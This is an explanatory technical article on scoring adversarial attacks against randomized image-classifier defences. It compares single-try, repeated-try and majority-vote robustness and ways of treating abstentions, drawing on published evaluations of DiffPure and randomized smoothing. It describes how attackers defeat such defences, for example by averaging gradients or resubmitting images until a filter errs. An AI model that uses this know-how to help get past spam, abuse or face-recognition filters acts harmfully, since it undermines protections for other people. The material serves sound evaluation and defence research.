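# Scoring attacks on nondeterministic defences: abstentions, repeated tries and stopping rules

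## What does it mean to attack a classifier whose answers vary?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers have known for over a decade that an attacker can usually make one return a wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a human to notice. Some defences against this rely on chance. They add noise to the picture, shift it by a random amount, or take a vote over random copies. Such a defence is called nondeterministic if it may return "ship" for a picture on one query and "truck" for the same picture on the next. A draw is one run of the defence on an input, with fresh randomness. An attack that succeeds on one draw can fail on another, so the reported robustness depends partly on how the evaluator scores the attack.

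### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. Work on defences nearly always requires the altered input $x'$ to lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a natural input $x$, so that the true class stays the same. A barely changed picture of a ship still shows a ship, so any other answer is a mistake. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand.

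Most papers measure the distance in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the picture. A digital colour picture stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (on a scale where 255 becomes 1) lets the attacker change every number by up to 8. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit allows a large change in one place or small changes in many. For example, a distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 in one pixel, or of 8 in each of a thousand pixels (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench* uses limits of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.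 On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes, its L-infinity limit is 4/255.

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every permitted alteration. Nobody can try every alteration, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators therefore run an attack and measure the fraction of inputs that the classifier still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more inputs. A certificate, which is a proof that no alteration below some size can change the answer, gives a lower bound. The attack success rate is the fraction of test inputs on which the attack succeeded. For a classifier with fixed answers, it equals 100% minus the measured robust accuracy, apart from any difference due to inputs that the classifier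 got wrong before the attack, which some papers leave out of the test set.

How much the attacker knows also matters. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and a full description of the defence. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying. Random numbers that the defence generates afresh for each query meet both conditions. The attacker knows their distribution but not the next values.

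### How an attack searches, and how AutoAttack combines several

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss function $L$, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the true class $y$. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) set it out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the attack starts from a random point inside the permitted region $B$ around $x$ and repeats one update, which for the L-infinity norm is

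$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Every value moves by the same small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction worsens the network's prediction. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ then clips any value that is past the limit back to it. The attacker repeats this tens to thousands of times and keeps the final picture.

PGD can fail for reasons such as a badly chosen step size or a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident, and a failed attack makes a defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built the AutoAttack suite to reduce that risk. It contains two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different loss functions; FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the network's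 answer; and Square Attack, which searches at random, guided by the network's scores instead of gradients. An input counts as broken if at least one of the four attacks finds an adversarial example. The suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes attack suites such as AutoAttack, run at a single size limit, as the common way to evaluate robustness, but objects that the resulting figure does not show how far the attacks fell short of the worst case.

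On the leaderboard, AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, each only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. With a deterministic classifier, this saves time without changing the score, because an input misclassified once will be misclassified again. A nondeterministic defence may classify the same input correctly on another try.

### Where the variation comes from

Some defences transform the input at random. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds two steps before an ordinary ImageNet network. The first resizes the picture from 299 pixels across to a random size between 299 and 330. The second pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 331. Together they allow 12,528 patterns for a single picture, and the attacker does not know which one will apply. Other defences randomise the network itself. *Stochastic Activation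 Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) switches off a random subset of the network's internal signals on each run and scales up the rest to compensate. Weak signals are more likely to be dropped.

Purification cleans the picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, was introduced by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds a modest amount of Gaussian noise to the picture, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's alteration without destroying the features the classifier needs to recognise the picture. The initial noise is random, and so is one term in the equation that DiffPure solves to remove it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues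 (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, name the initial noise as the only random component, but in the formulation of Nie and colleagues an evaluator must fix both to repeat a draw exactly.

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. With infinitely many copies, the answer would never vary. A real system can use only a limited number, so two queries on the same picture can produce different vote counts. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues therefore tests whether the top class's lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and abstains if it isn't. On unattacked ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

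Language models' answers vary for a different reason. A model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and one is usually chosen at random according to those probabilities. This randomness isn't intended as a defence, but it means the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next.

The random numbers in all of these systems normally come from a generator that starts from a seed. Resetting the seed to the same value before every query makes the answers repeatable. Lucas and colleagues used this method to build deterministic versions of three published defences, including smoothing and DiffPure.

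### Three probabilities for one input

A draw on an input $x'$ ends in one of three ways: the defence names the correct class, names a wrong class, or abstains. Let $p_c$, $p_w$ and $p_a$ be the probabilities of those outcomes for that input, so that

$$p_c + p_w + p_a = 1.$$

For a deterministic classifier, one of the three probabilities is 1 and the others are 0. Defences such as random resizing or DiffPure always name a class, so $p_a = 0$ for them. A smoothed classifier can produce all three outcomes. The probabilities vary from one input to the next, and an evaluator can only estimate them by running the classifier repeatedly on each input.

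An unaltered picture has these probabilities too, and its $p_w$ can be above zero. Xie and colleagues tested on 5,000 pictures that all of their undefended networks classified correctly. With random resizing and padding but no attack, the accuracy of one network fell from 100% to 97.3%, averaged over three runs. So when a defence gets an altered picture wrong on one draw, the alteration may not be the cause.

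The same $x'$ is therefore an adversarial example on some draws and a harmless picture on others, so one can only say how large $p_w$ is, not whether $x'$ is adversarial. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) argue in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* that it no longer makes sense to speak of a set of adversarial examples when the classifier is randomized. They replaced the set with a security game, a device from cryptography in which an attacker and a system follow a written procedure that ends in a score.

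In their game, the attacker receives a collection of natural pictures, the size limit, a number $N$ of allowed submissions, and as much of the classifier's code as the assumed level of knowledge permits. The attacker may query the classifier on any input and see the answer. To score, the attacker submits a candidate $x'$ made from some picture $x$. The game runs the classifier on $x'$ once, with fresh randomness, and awards a point if the answer is the target class and $x'$ is within the limit. The attacker may submit only one candidate per picture; otherwise, they could collect points by resubmitting one success with a few pixels changed. If the attacker earns $n$ points from $N$ submissions, the success rate is $n/N$.

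That rate is itself random. If a point requires any wrong class, its expected value is the average of $p_w$ over the submitted candidates:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{N}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_w(x'_i).$$

Defences can fail in different ways and still give the same average success rate. Suppose 100 candidates each have $p_w = 0.5$. The expected success rate is 50%, and repeated plays of the game will scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Now suppose that 50 candidates always fool the defence and the other 50 never do. The success rate is again 50%, but this time on every play. Sharad and colleagues observed both patterns on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They classified 100 altered pictures from each attack 200 times each. When the defence was a fixed smoothing filter, each picture either fooled it every time or never did. When they added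 random noise to the pixels before the filter, many pictures had success probabilities spread between 0 and 1.

The game fixes one way of scoring, and some of its details are debatable. An attacker with full knowledge can simulate the classifier as often as they like while preparing a candidate, but gets only one scored draw on it. The untargeted version compares the answer on $x'$ with the answer on $x$, not with the true label. For a nondeterministic defence, both answers are random draws, so an unlucky answer on the natural picture $x$ can earn the attacker a point. Taken literally, the rule also gives the attacker a point whenever the defence names a class for $x$ and then abstains on $x'$.

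### The random defences of 2018

Around 2018 several groups proposed randomness as a defence in its own right. Dhillon and colleagues used game theory, treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the best strategy for each side is generally random. Xie and colleagues relied on the number of possible random patterns. They wrote that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 at once, which they called "computationally impossible", so they tested against attackers who prepared for a fixed few. The early results looked good against one iterative attack, which cut an undefended network's accuracy to 0%. On the same altered pictures, the network was 96.9% accurate once the random steps were placed in front of it. The strongest attack they tested cut the defended network's accuracy to 32.8%.

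Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them appeared strong because their gradients were missing, misleading or random, which stalls an attack such as PGD without making the classifier any more robust. To overcome random gradients, they averaged over several draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), so that the altered picture works on most draws instead of one. The attacker only has to sample from the 12,528 patterns, not enumerate them. This attack reduced the resizing defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though the scoring rule favoured the defence by counting an attack on a picture as successful only if all ten draws were wrong.

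Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that their attack reduced the accuracy of activation pruning to 0% at a limit of 0.031, or roughly 8/255. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the attackers' re-implementation answered after a single random run, whereas the original defence averages the network's output over many runs before it answers. The 0% figure therefore applied to a system with a different rule for answering. Against the proper version, averaging over 100 runs, the 2018 attack failed on most pictures. A different attack, which took its gradients from the network without the pruning, still reduced the accuracy to 0.1%.

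### What an evaluator has to decide

Croce and colleagues kept nondeterministic defences off their leaderboard, partly because standard attacks are unreliable against them and partly because for such classifiers "even the definition of robust accuracy differs". Croce and Hein did evaluate some, with a modified procedure. They averaged each gradient over 20 computations, dropped FAB because its results lie so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise undoes them, and for each input kept the attack that did best on average over five runs. Variants of this procedure remain in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a random defence with the randomized version of AutoAttack and averaged gradients, and cautions that the result is not a worst-case bound over all possible attacks.

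Suppose a classifier labels an altered picture correctly with probability $p_c = 0.6$, labels it wrongly with probability $p_w = 0.3$ and abstains with probability $p_a = 0.1$. If the evaluator scores a single draw, the defence will most likely succeed. If the attacker is allowed ten tries, the probability of at least one wrong answer is about 97%. Under a majority vote over many draws, the picture counts as correctly classified, and under the ten-out-of-ten rule, which requires every draw to be wrong, the attack has practically no chance. Abstentions could count as failures, successes or neither. If the attack program stops at the first wrong draw, it will record the attack as a success, although a new draw on the saved picture would be wrong only 30% of the time. The evaluator also has to decide whether to re-test the saved picture, and on how many draws.

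## Is the attacker allowed one try or many, and how much does it matter?

Some papers report robustness against an attacker who may submit an altered picture once, and others against an attacker who may submit it many times. Still others report the robustness of a system that votes over many random draws before it answers. The three figures can differ widely for the same defence.

### Three scores for the same defence

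Take a finished attack that has produced one altered picture $x'_j$ for each of $S$ test pictures, and let $p_c(x'_j)$ be the probability that a fresh draw on that picture is correct. Assume for now that the defence never abstains, so that every other draw is wrong. Single-try robustness is the average of these probabilities:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} p_c(x'_j).$$

N-try robustness is the probability that $N$ fresh draws on the same picture are all correct, averaged over the pictures. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

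$$R_N = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} p_c(x'_j)^N.$$

Some papers call this worst-case robustness, although it covers only $N$ draws and not the worst that the noise could do. Majority-vote robustness is the share of pictures on which the most common answer over $K$ draws is the true class $y_j$. Its expected value is

$$V_K = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \Pr\big[\,y_j \text{ is the most common of } K \text{ answers on } x'_j\,\big].$$

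If $K$ is odd, the true class is sure to win when it takes more than half of the draws. Writing $p$ for $p_c(x'_j)$, the probability inside the sum is therefore at least

$$\sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\, p^{\,i}(1-p)^{K-i}.$$

It equals this sum when all the wrong draws on a picture give the same class. If the wrong draws are spread over several classes, the true class can win with fewer than half of the draws.

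Now let $p_c$ be 0.9 on every picture. Single-try robustness is 90%, and ten-try robustness is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A vote over 11 draws can fail only if at least six are wrong, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time. A deterministic classifier that gets 90% of the pictures right scores 90% on all three measures. The table adds two cases, with the vote calculated as if there were only one wrong class.

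| Probability that a draw is correct | Single try | Ten tries | Vote over 11 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every picture | 90% | 35% | 99.97% |
| 1 on half of the pictures, 0.8 on the other half | 90% | 55% | 99.4% |
| 1 on 90% of the pictures, 0 on the rest (deterministic) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.4 on every picture | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

Three of these defences have the same single-try robustness, and they differ on the other scores because their errors fall differently across the pictures. For any defence,

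$$R_1^N \le R_N \le R_1.$$

For a given single-try robustness, N-try robustness is lowest if the defence is equally likely to be right on every picture, and highest if it is always right on some pictures and always wrong on the rest. So if a paper reports only a single-try robustness of 90%, the defence's ten-try robustness could be anywhere from 35% to 90%.

The bottom row of the table shows that a vote can also hurt. As the number of draws grows, the vote settles on whichever class is most likely for that picture. More draws therefore help when that class is the true one, but make a wrong answer more likely when it isn't.

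### Resending the same picture

Lucas and colleagues argued that randomness makes a defence weaker against a persistent attacker. They called the effect the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Their attacker has a lot to gain from a single misclassification and can query the system easily and without risk. Because the attacker resends the same picture without trying to improve it, they need to see only the label that comes back.

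Lucas and colleagues compare two versions of one defence. The random version draws fresh noise for every query. If it labels a picture correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. The fixed-seed version resets the seed before every query, so the attacker gains nothing by resending a picture. They state that $p^N \le q$ is guaranteed, where $q$ is the fixed-seed version's accuracy on the picture, and that the inequality is strict whenever $p$ is below 1.

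They tested this on randomized smoothing with CIFAR-10 test pictures. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and ran the underlying network once on every copy. They then shuffled the 100,000 labels, divided them into groups of $n$, and took the most common label in each group as one answer of the smoothed classifier. With $n = 100$, this gives 1,000 answers per picture. The share of correct answers estimates $p$, and raising it to the power $N$ gives the picture's estimated chance of surviving $N$ submissions. For the fixed-seed version, they needed only one answer per picture and value of $n$, which was either right or wrong.

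The fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed level as the number of submissions rose, while the random version's accuracy fell. The random version was less accurate at every group size tested, including 100, the size taken from the published defence. The copies came from ordinary test pictures with no adversarial alteration, so the attacker in this experiment succeeds only by resubmitting a picture until the random draw causes an error.

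A vote over 100 copies is enough to rule out unlucky draws only for pictures on which the true class has a comfortable lead. If each noisy copy of a picture gets the right label with probability 0.55 and there is one rival class, a vote over 101 copies is correct only about 84% of the time, and ten such votes are all correct only about 18% of the time. Larger votes reduce the number of pictures close enough to a tie to have this problem, but don't eliminate them.

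The guarantee that $p^N \le q$ is too strong, because it can fail on a single picture. A fixed seed gets a given picture either always right or always wrong, so $q$ is 1 or 0. Suppose a random draw is correct with probability 0.99 on each of 100 pictures. A fixed seed will get about one of them wrong, and on that picture $q = 0$, while the random version has about a 90% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. The inequality does hold on average over seeds, because the average of $q$ over all possible seeds is $p$, which is never below $p^N$. Over a large test set, the average is usually what matters. In this example, the fixed-seed version is right on about 99 of the 100 pictures, and the random version survives ten tries on about 90. But an honest user whose picture the fixed seed gets wrong will get the wrong answer however often they retry.

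The averaging step also assumes that the attacker chose the picture without regard to the seed. If the attacker knows the seed and tailors the alteration to it, the fixed-seed version's accuracy can fall well below $p$.

### Replaying a known mistake

Lucas and colleagues' attacker needs only one success, but one who wants many does better against a deterministic classifier, as Goodfellow (2019) argued in *A Research Agenda*. He starts from the test set attack, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) described in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes $1/r$ submissions on average if the error rate is $r$. The attacker then keeps sending that picture, because a deterministic classifier will get it wrong every time.

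Goodfellow gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may make 10,000 submissions. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 submissions and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate under attack to 99.5%. Holding that rate to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, doesn't help here because it generally leaves the error rate on ordinary pictures unchanged or makes it slightly worse.

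A random mistake is less useful to this attacker, because a picture that fooled the defence once will fool it again only at its own rate, $p_w$. Since the first mistake may have been a fluke, the attacker has to keep a running estimate of each picture's $p_w$ and decide when to stop looking for a better picture. The first and third defences in the table illustrate the difference. Over 10,000 submissions, the attacker gets about 1,000 wrong answers from the random defence with $p_c = 0.9$ on every picture, and about 9,990 from the deterministic classifier that is right on 90% of pictures.

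The same comparison limits where the Nag Factor applies. If the attacker can switch pictures, the first wrong answer comes after ten submissions on average from either defence. Randomness makes the defence weaker only when the attacker is limited to one or a few pictures that the deterministic classifier gets right. This is common. For example, someone who wants to post a particular banned photograph can't use a different one instead.

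Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model, random or not, is a "sitting duck" and that defences should keep changing after deployment. If the attacker finds a picture on which some wrong class is more likely than the true one, $p_w$ is at least 50%, and the attacker can exploit that picture indefinitely. A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had argued, in their discussion of the test set attack, that a classifier with fewer errors should be harder to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, gave a different view in a subsection of his own, arguing that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat.

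Repeatability also matters to an attacker who has only one try but owns a copy of the system. If the classifier is deterministic, they can test pictures on the copy until one works, and that picture will also work on the real system. With a random defence, they can use the copy to learn $p_w$ for each picture, but their one live submission still succeeds only with that probability.

### What a fixed seed leaves open

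Resetting the seed stops an attacker from gaining anything by resending the same picture, but they can still send a slightly different one. Although the noise stays the same, the sum of picture and noise changes, which can change the answer near the boundary between two classes. Goodfellow considered a related defence that stores every input and abstains when one is repeated. He expected attackers to respond by adding noise or making other small changes to their inputs.

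If the defence draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker who knows which altered picture has the highest $p_w$ can do no better than to resend it. If the seed is fixed, the attacker can get a different answer only by changing the picture. A new variant usually helps less than a fresh draw would, because two nearly identical pictures with the same noise mostly get the same label. Varying the picture can still be enough to cause an error. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a deterministic classifier for handwritten digits, then the best known defence on that data set, by drawing a line at a random angle across the picture. The median number of queries before the first error was six. The lines went far beyond the small alterations that robust accuracy normally allows, so the result is weak evidence about that score. But it shows that a deterministic answer gives little protection once the attacker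 may vary the input freely.

In some systems, the input itself varies between attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its digital identity guidelines that a biometric measurement, such as a face scan, contains noise and depends on how the person presents themselves to the sensor. Because two scans of one face are never identical, a face-recognition system would give users and attackers something close to a new draw at each attempt, even with a fixed seed.

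Fixing the seed can also make the attacker's search easier. Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against random and fixed-seed versions of three defences. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote used about five copies. The two versions were also nearly equally robust for a defence that adds noise and then refines the picture with an energy-based model, which is a network that scores how natural a picture looks. DiffPure, however, kept 67% robust accuracy with one seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Rotating three seeds was enough to match fresh noise.

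Lucas and colleagues concluded from these tests that the deterministic versions were similarly robust, but a fall from 88% to 67% is large. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If every picture had a 0.88 probability of withstanding a single try, the random version would fall to 68% after three tries and 60% after four, so the fixed seed would be the better choice from the fourth try on. If the failures were concentrated on 12% of the pictures, the random version would stay at 88% and the fixed seed would be worse at any number of tries. Rotation among $k$ seeds is a compromise, since an attacker who resends one picture has seen every possible answer after $k$ submissions.

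Fixing the seed has another drawback for randomized smoothing, because the certificate relies on fresh random noise that the attacker cannot know in advance. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate no longer holds once the seed is fixed and known, even though their attacks gained nothing from knowing the seed.

### The case for ten tries

Most evaluations of purification defences used to score one draw per picture. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring ten, with in mind an attacker who profits from one success, such as a login, and can resubmit a picture at a manageable cost. Another of their examples is a laboratory door with face recognition that allows five attempts. They estimate single-try robustness as the share of all draws that were correct, and ten-try robustness as the share of pictures for which all ten draws were correct.

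They gave two reasons. First, a single draw records only success or failure, so it cannot show whether the picture would fail 5% or 95% of the time. In their attack on DiffPure, 46% of the pictures fooled the defence on some draws but not others. Second, using several draws takes little extra computation, because an attack that averages gradients already runs several at every step and can also use them to score the picture from the previous step. Wang and colleagues advise using at least as many draws as the attacker has tries, because an estimate from fewer tends to overstate robustness.

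Their strongest evidence comes from pictures that nobody had attacked. On 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, DiffPure was correct on 90.98% of draws, but it was correct on all ten draws for only 76.56% of the pictures. An attacker could therefore get a wrong label for almost a quarter of the pictures by submitting each one unaltered up to ten times.

If every picture had been equally likely to fail, a single-try figure of 90.98% would have implied a ten-try figure of about 39%. The measured figure was much higher, at 76.56%, because the errors were concentrated in a minority of pictures. The percentages correspond to 462 wrong draws on 120 pictures, an average of nearly four in ten for each, and none on the other 392.

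Wang and colleagues measured the same two quantities for other defences and data sets, again without an attack. GDMP, a purification method, uses the original picture to guide how noise is removed. LM adjusts the picture to make it more likely under a diffusion model. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, and Imagenette has ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet.

| Defence and data set, no attack | Correct, averaged over draws | Correct on all ten draws |
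|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| LM, CIFAR-10 | 87.77% | 74.61% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-100 | 53.18% | 26.52% |
| DiffPure, Imagenette | 97.03% | 95.31% |

The gap is under two percentage points on the easy classes and almost 27 on the hundred-class set. Any ten-try figure under attack should therefore be compared with the ten-try figure without an attack. If DiffPure on CIFAR-10 had a ten-try robustness of 70%, a comparison with 90.98% would suggest that the attack had lowered accuracy by 21 points, when only about 7 of those points would be due to the altered pictures.

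### The case for a vote

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, agreed that one draw is too few but objected to both of Wang and colleagues' figures. The figure of ten makes sense if the system blocks the attacker after ten failures. Filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material often keep no record of earlier queries, so the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. Any randomised defence will then fail eventually, unless its probability of error is negligible for every possible draw.

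This objection is sound, and it applies to every fixed number of tries. Gaussian noise can take any value, so $p_w$ is rarely exactly zero, and N-try robustness falls towards zero as $N$ grows. For an attacker with unlimited tries, the average number of submissions needed, $1/p_w$, is more informative. It is ten for a picture with $p_w = 0.1$ and 10,000 for one with $p_w = 0.0001$. A filter that takes 10,000 submissions on average to beat may be good enough if each one takes the attacker time or money.

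Kassis and colleagues' objection to the average over draws, that a few fragile pictures can dominate it, is weaker. Every picture has the same weight in the average, so one that fails on a single draw out of ten lowers it by only a tenth of that weight. The ten-try figure is more sensitive to fragile pictures because it counts the same picture as a complete failure. The real weakness of the average, shared by the success rate in Sharad and colleagues' game, is that constant failure on a few pictures can give the same value as occasional failure on many.

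As an alternative, they propose that the defence purify the picture several times and return the most common label, and that evaluators report majority-vote robustness. For the same draws, this figure cannot be lower than N-try robustness, because the vote is correct whenever all the draws are. The two can also move in opposite directions as the number of draws grows. Under Kassis and colleagues' attack on DiffPure, going from one draw to ten cut N-try robustness from 35% to 17% but raised majority-vote robustness from 35% to 39%.

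Voting also improves accuracy on unattacked pictures. In their tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 89.06% with one draw to 91.02% with ten and 92.19% with 128. A small vote added little time, because the graphics processor can purify several copies of a small picture in parallel. Purification took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128. On the larger ImageNet pictures, it took about 7 seconds for one copy and 25 for eight.

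The two papers measure unattacked accuracy differently. Alongside their worst-case results, Kassis and colleagues report 89.06%, using one draw per picture, while Wang and colleagues report 76.56%, requiring ten correct draws per picture. The difference therefore doesn't show which version of DiffPure was better. Kassis and colleagues chose one draw because the defence normally answers an honest user with a single draw, while the attacker may retry.

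A majority-vote robustness score applies only to a system that votes. It doesn't show that a deployed system is safe if that system answers after a single draw. If the system does vote, using fresh noise each time, the attacker can resend the picture until a vote goes wrong. Kassis and colleagues' objection to a fixed ten tries therefore applies to their own remedy, since their score counts one vote per picture. With $p_c = 0.9$ and 11 draws per vote, an attacker has only a 0.3% chance of success in ten submissions, but a 26% chance in a thousand. The evaluator can fix this by treating the whole vote as one draw and applying the N-try formula, as Lucas and colleagues did with smoothing.

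Wang and colleagues raised a different concern, that voting can make a random defence behave almost like a deterministic one and so give up whatever benefit the randomness had. Going by Goodfellow's replay argument, that benefit might be that an attacker can't rely on a successful picture working again. Suppose an attacker has found a picture with $p_w = 0.6$. It works six times in ten against single draws, but about 98% of the time against a vote over 101 draws with one wrong class, so the attacker can reuse it against the vote with little risk of failure.

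### Which score suits which attacker

Single-try robustness is a suitable measure when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. Goodfellow describes a guarded entrance where a camera checks each visitor against a list of people allowed in. An intruder wearing glasses with a pattern designed to fool the camera risks arrest if the pattern fails, and is unlikely to come back with another pair. Gilmer and colleagues mention a social media site that bans a user after the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture. In both cases, the average over randomly chosen pictures can still overstate the defence's robustness. If the intruders can buy the same recognition system, they can test many faces and patterns in private and send the person with the best chance, so the relevant figure is the highest $p_w$ they can find.

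Where the system locks after a known number of failures, N-try robustness with that number is the natural choice. NIST, for example, allows a biometric system at most five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it can detect fakes such as masks, as NIST requires of face recognition. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and must switch off biometric login after at most 50 failures in a row, or 100 with detection of fakes. At the minimum delay, an attacker could use the 90 attempts between the tenth failure and the hundredth in about 45 minutes. With $p_c = 0.99$ on every input, ten-try robustness is 90% and hundred-try robustness is 37%, so an evaluator who set $N$ to 10 instead of 100 would greatly overstate the protection. The N-try formula is only a simplified model of these limits, because it assumes $N$ draws on one altered picture,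 while the limits count every failed attempt, even if the attacker changes the input in between.

For a spammer, the figure that matters is instead the share of messages that get through, because each one that does is worth something and no single failure matters much. If the spammer sends a wide variety of messages, that share is 100% minus single-try robustness. If they send the same message repeatedly, it is the $p_w$ of that message, and they will pick the one with the highest $p_w$ they have found. A deterministic filter is most dangerous to use against this kind of attacker, because a message that passes once will pass every time.

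Other attackers of unguarded filters need only one success. Goodfellow's example is a detector of fake pictures on a site where anyone can open anonymous accounts. The attacker uploads many candidates, sees which ones the detector flags, and spreads the first one that passes, which now looks more credible than it would have without a detector. The expected number of submissions describes this attacker better than any fixed $N$, provided that the evaluator also allows the attacker to change pictures between tries. Many different fakes would serve the purpose, so the attacker needs only the one that the detector is worst at catching.

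## Should an abstention count as a failure of the defence?

The formulas for single-try and N-try robustness assumed that every draw returns a class. If the defence can also abstain, an evaluator who attacks $S$ pictures and takes one draw on each counts $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong answers and $A$ abstentions. Papers compute robust accuracy from these counts in three ways, and the choice can change which of two defences scores higher.

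### Three scoring rules

The error rule treats an abstention as a failure of the defence, the safe rule treats it as a success, and the answered-only rule leaves it out of the count. In the table's example, an attack on 100 pictures ends in 60 correct answers, 25 abstentions and 15 wrong answers.

| Rule | Robust accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rule | $C/S$ | 60% |
| Safe rule | $(C+A)/S$ | 85% |
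| Answered-only rule | $C/(C+W)$ | 80% (60 of 75) |

The answered-only score is at least the error-rule score and at most the safe-rule score, and all three are equal if the defence never abstains. For a nondeterministic defence, the expected score is the average of $p_c$ under the error rule and 1 minus the average of $p_w$ under the safe rule. Under the answered-only rule, the evaluator should divide the sum of $p_c$ over all pictures by the sum of $p_c + p_w$. Averaging each picture's own ratio instead would give a picture the defence rarely answers as much weight as one it always answers.

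Published results show how much it matters whether abstentions count as failures. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence, FLSS, that adds noise to a network's features, the numbers it computes from the picture before choosing a class. FLSS draws 100 noisy versions of the features, classifies each one, and on CIFAR-10 abstains unless at least 33 give the same class. The paper compares FLSS with AWP, an adversarially trained network, and CCAT, a network trained to have low confidence on altered pictures. AWP and CCAT abstain when their confidence is low.

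They ran six attacks on every picture. A picture counted as correct only if the defence answered correctly under all six, and as wrong if it answered wrongly under at least one. They reported the answered-only figure, and the other two can be calculated from their counts.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Error rule | Answered-only rule | Safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 44.1% | 53.0% | 61.0% |
| FLSS | 43.2% | 56.2% | 66.3% |
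| CCAT | 0% | 0% | 91.5% |

A different defence ranks first under each rule. For every picture, at least one attack made CCAT abstain or answer wrongly, so it scores zero under the error rule. But it gave a wrong answer on only 8.5% of the pictures, so it is far ahead under the safe rule.

The answered-only rule helps someone who has received an answer decide how far to trust it. It is a poor measure of a whole system because a defence can raise its score by abstaining more often. For example, a defence that gets one picture out of 100 right and abstains on the rest scores 100%.

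### What happens after an abstention

Counting an abstention as safe suits systems that can easily hand the decision to a person. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home assistant that has to send a private text message. If the recipient is unclear, the assistant can ask its owner, which takes a few seconds, whereas a confident mistake would send the message to the wrong person.

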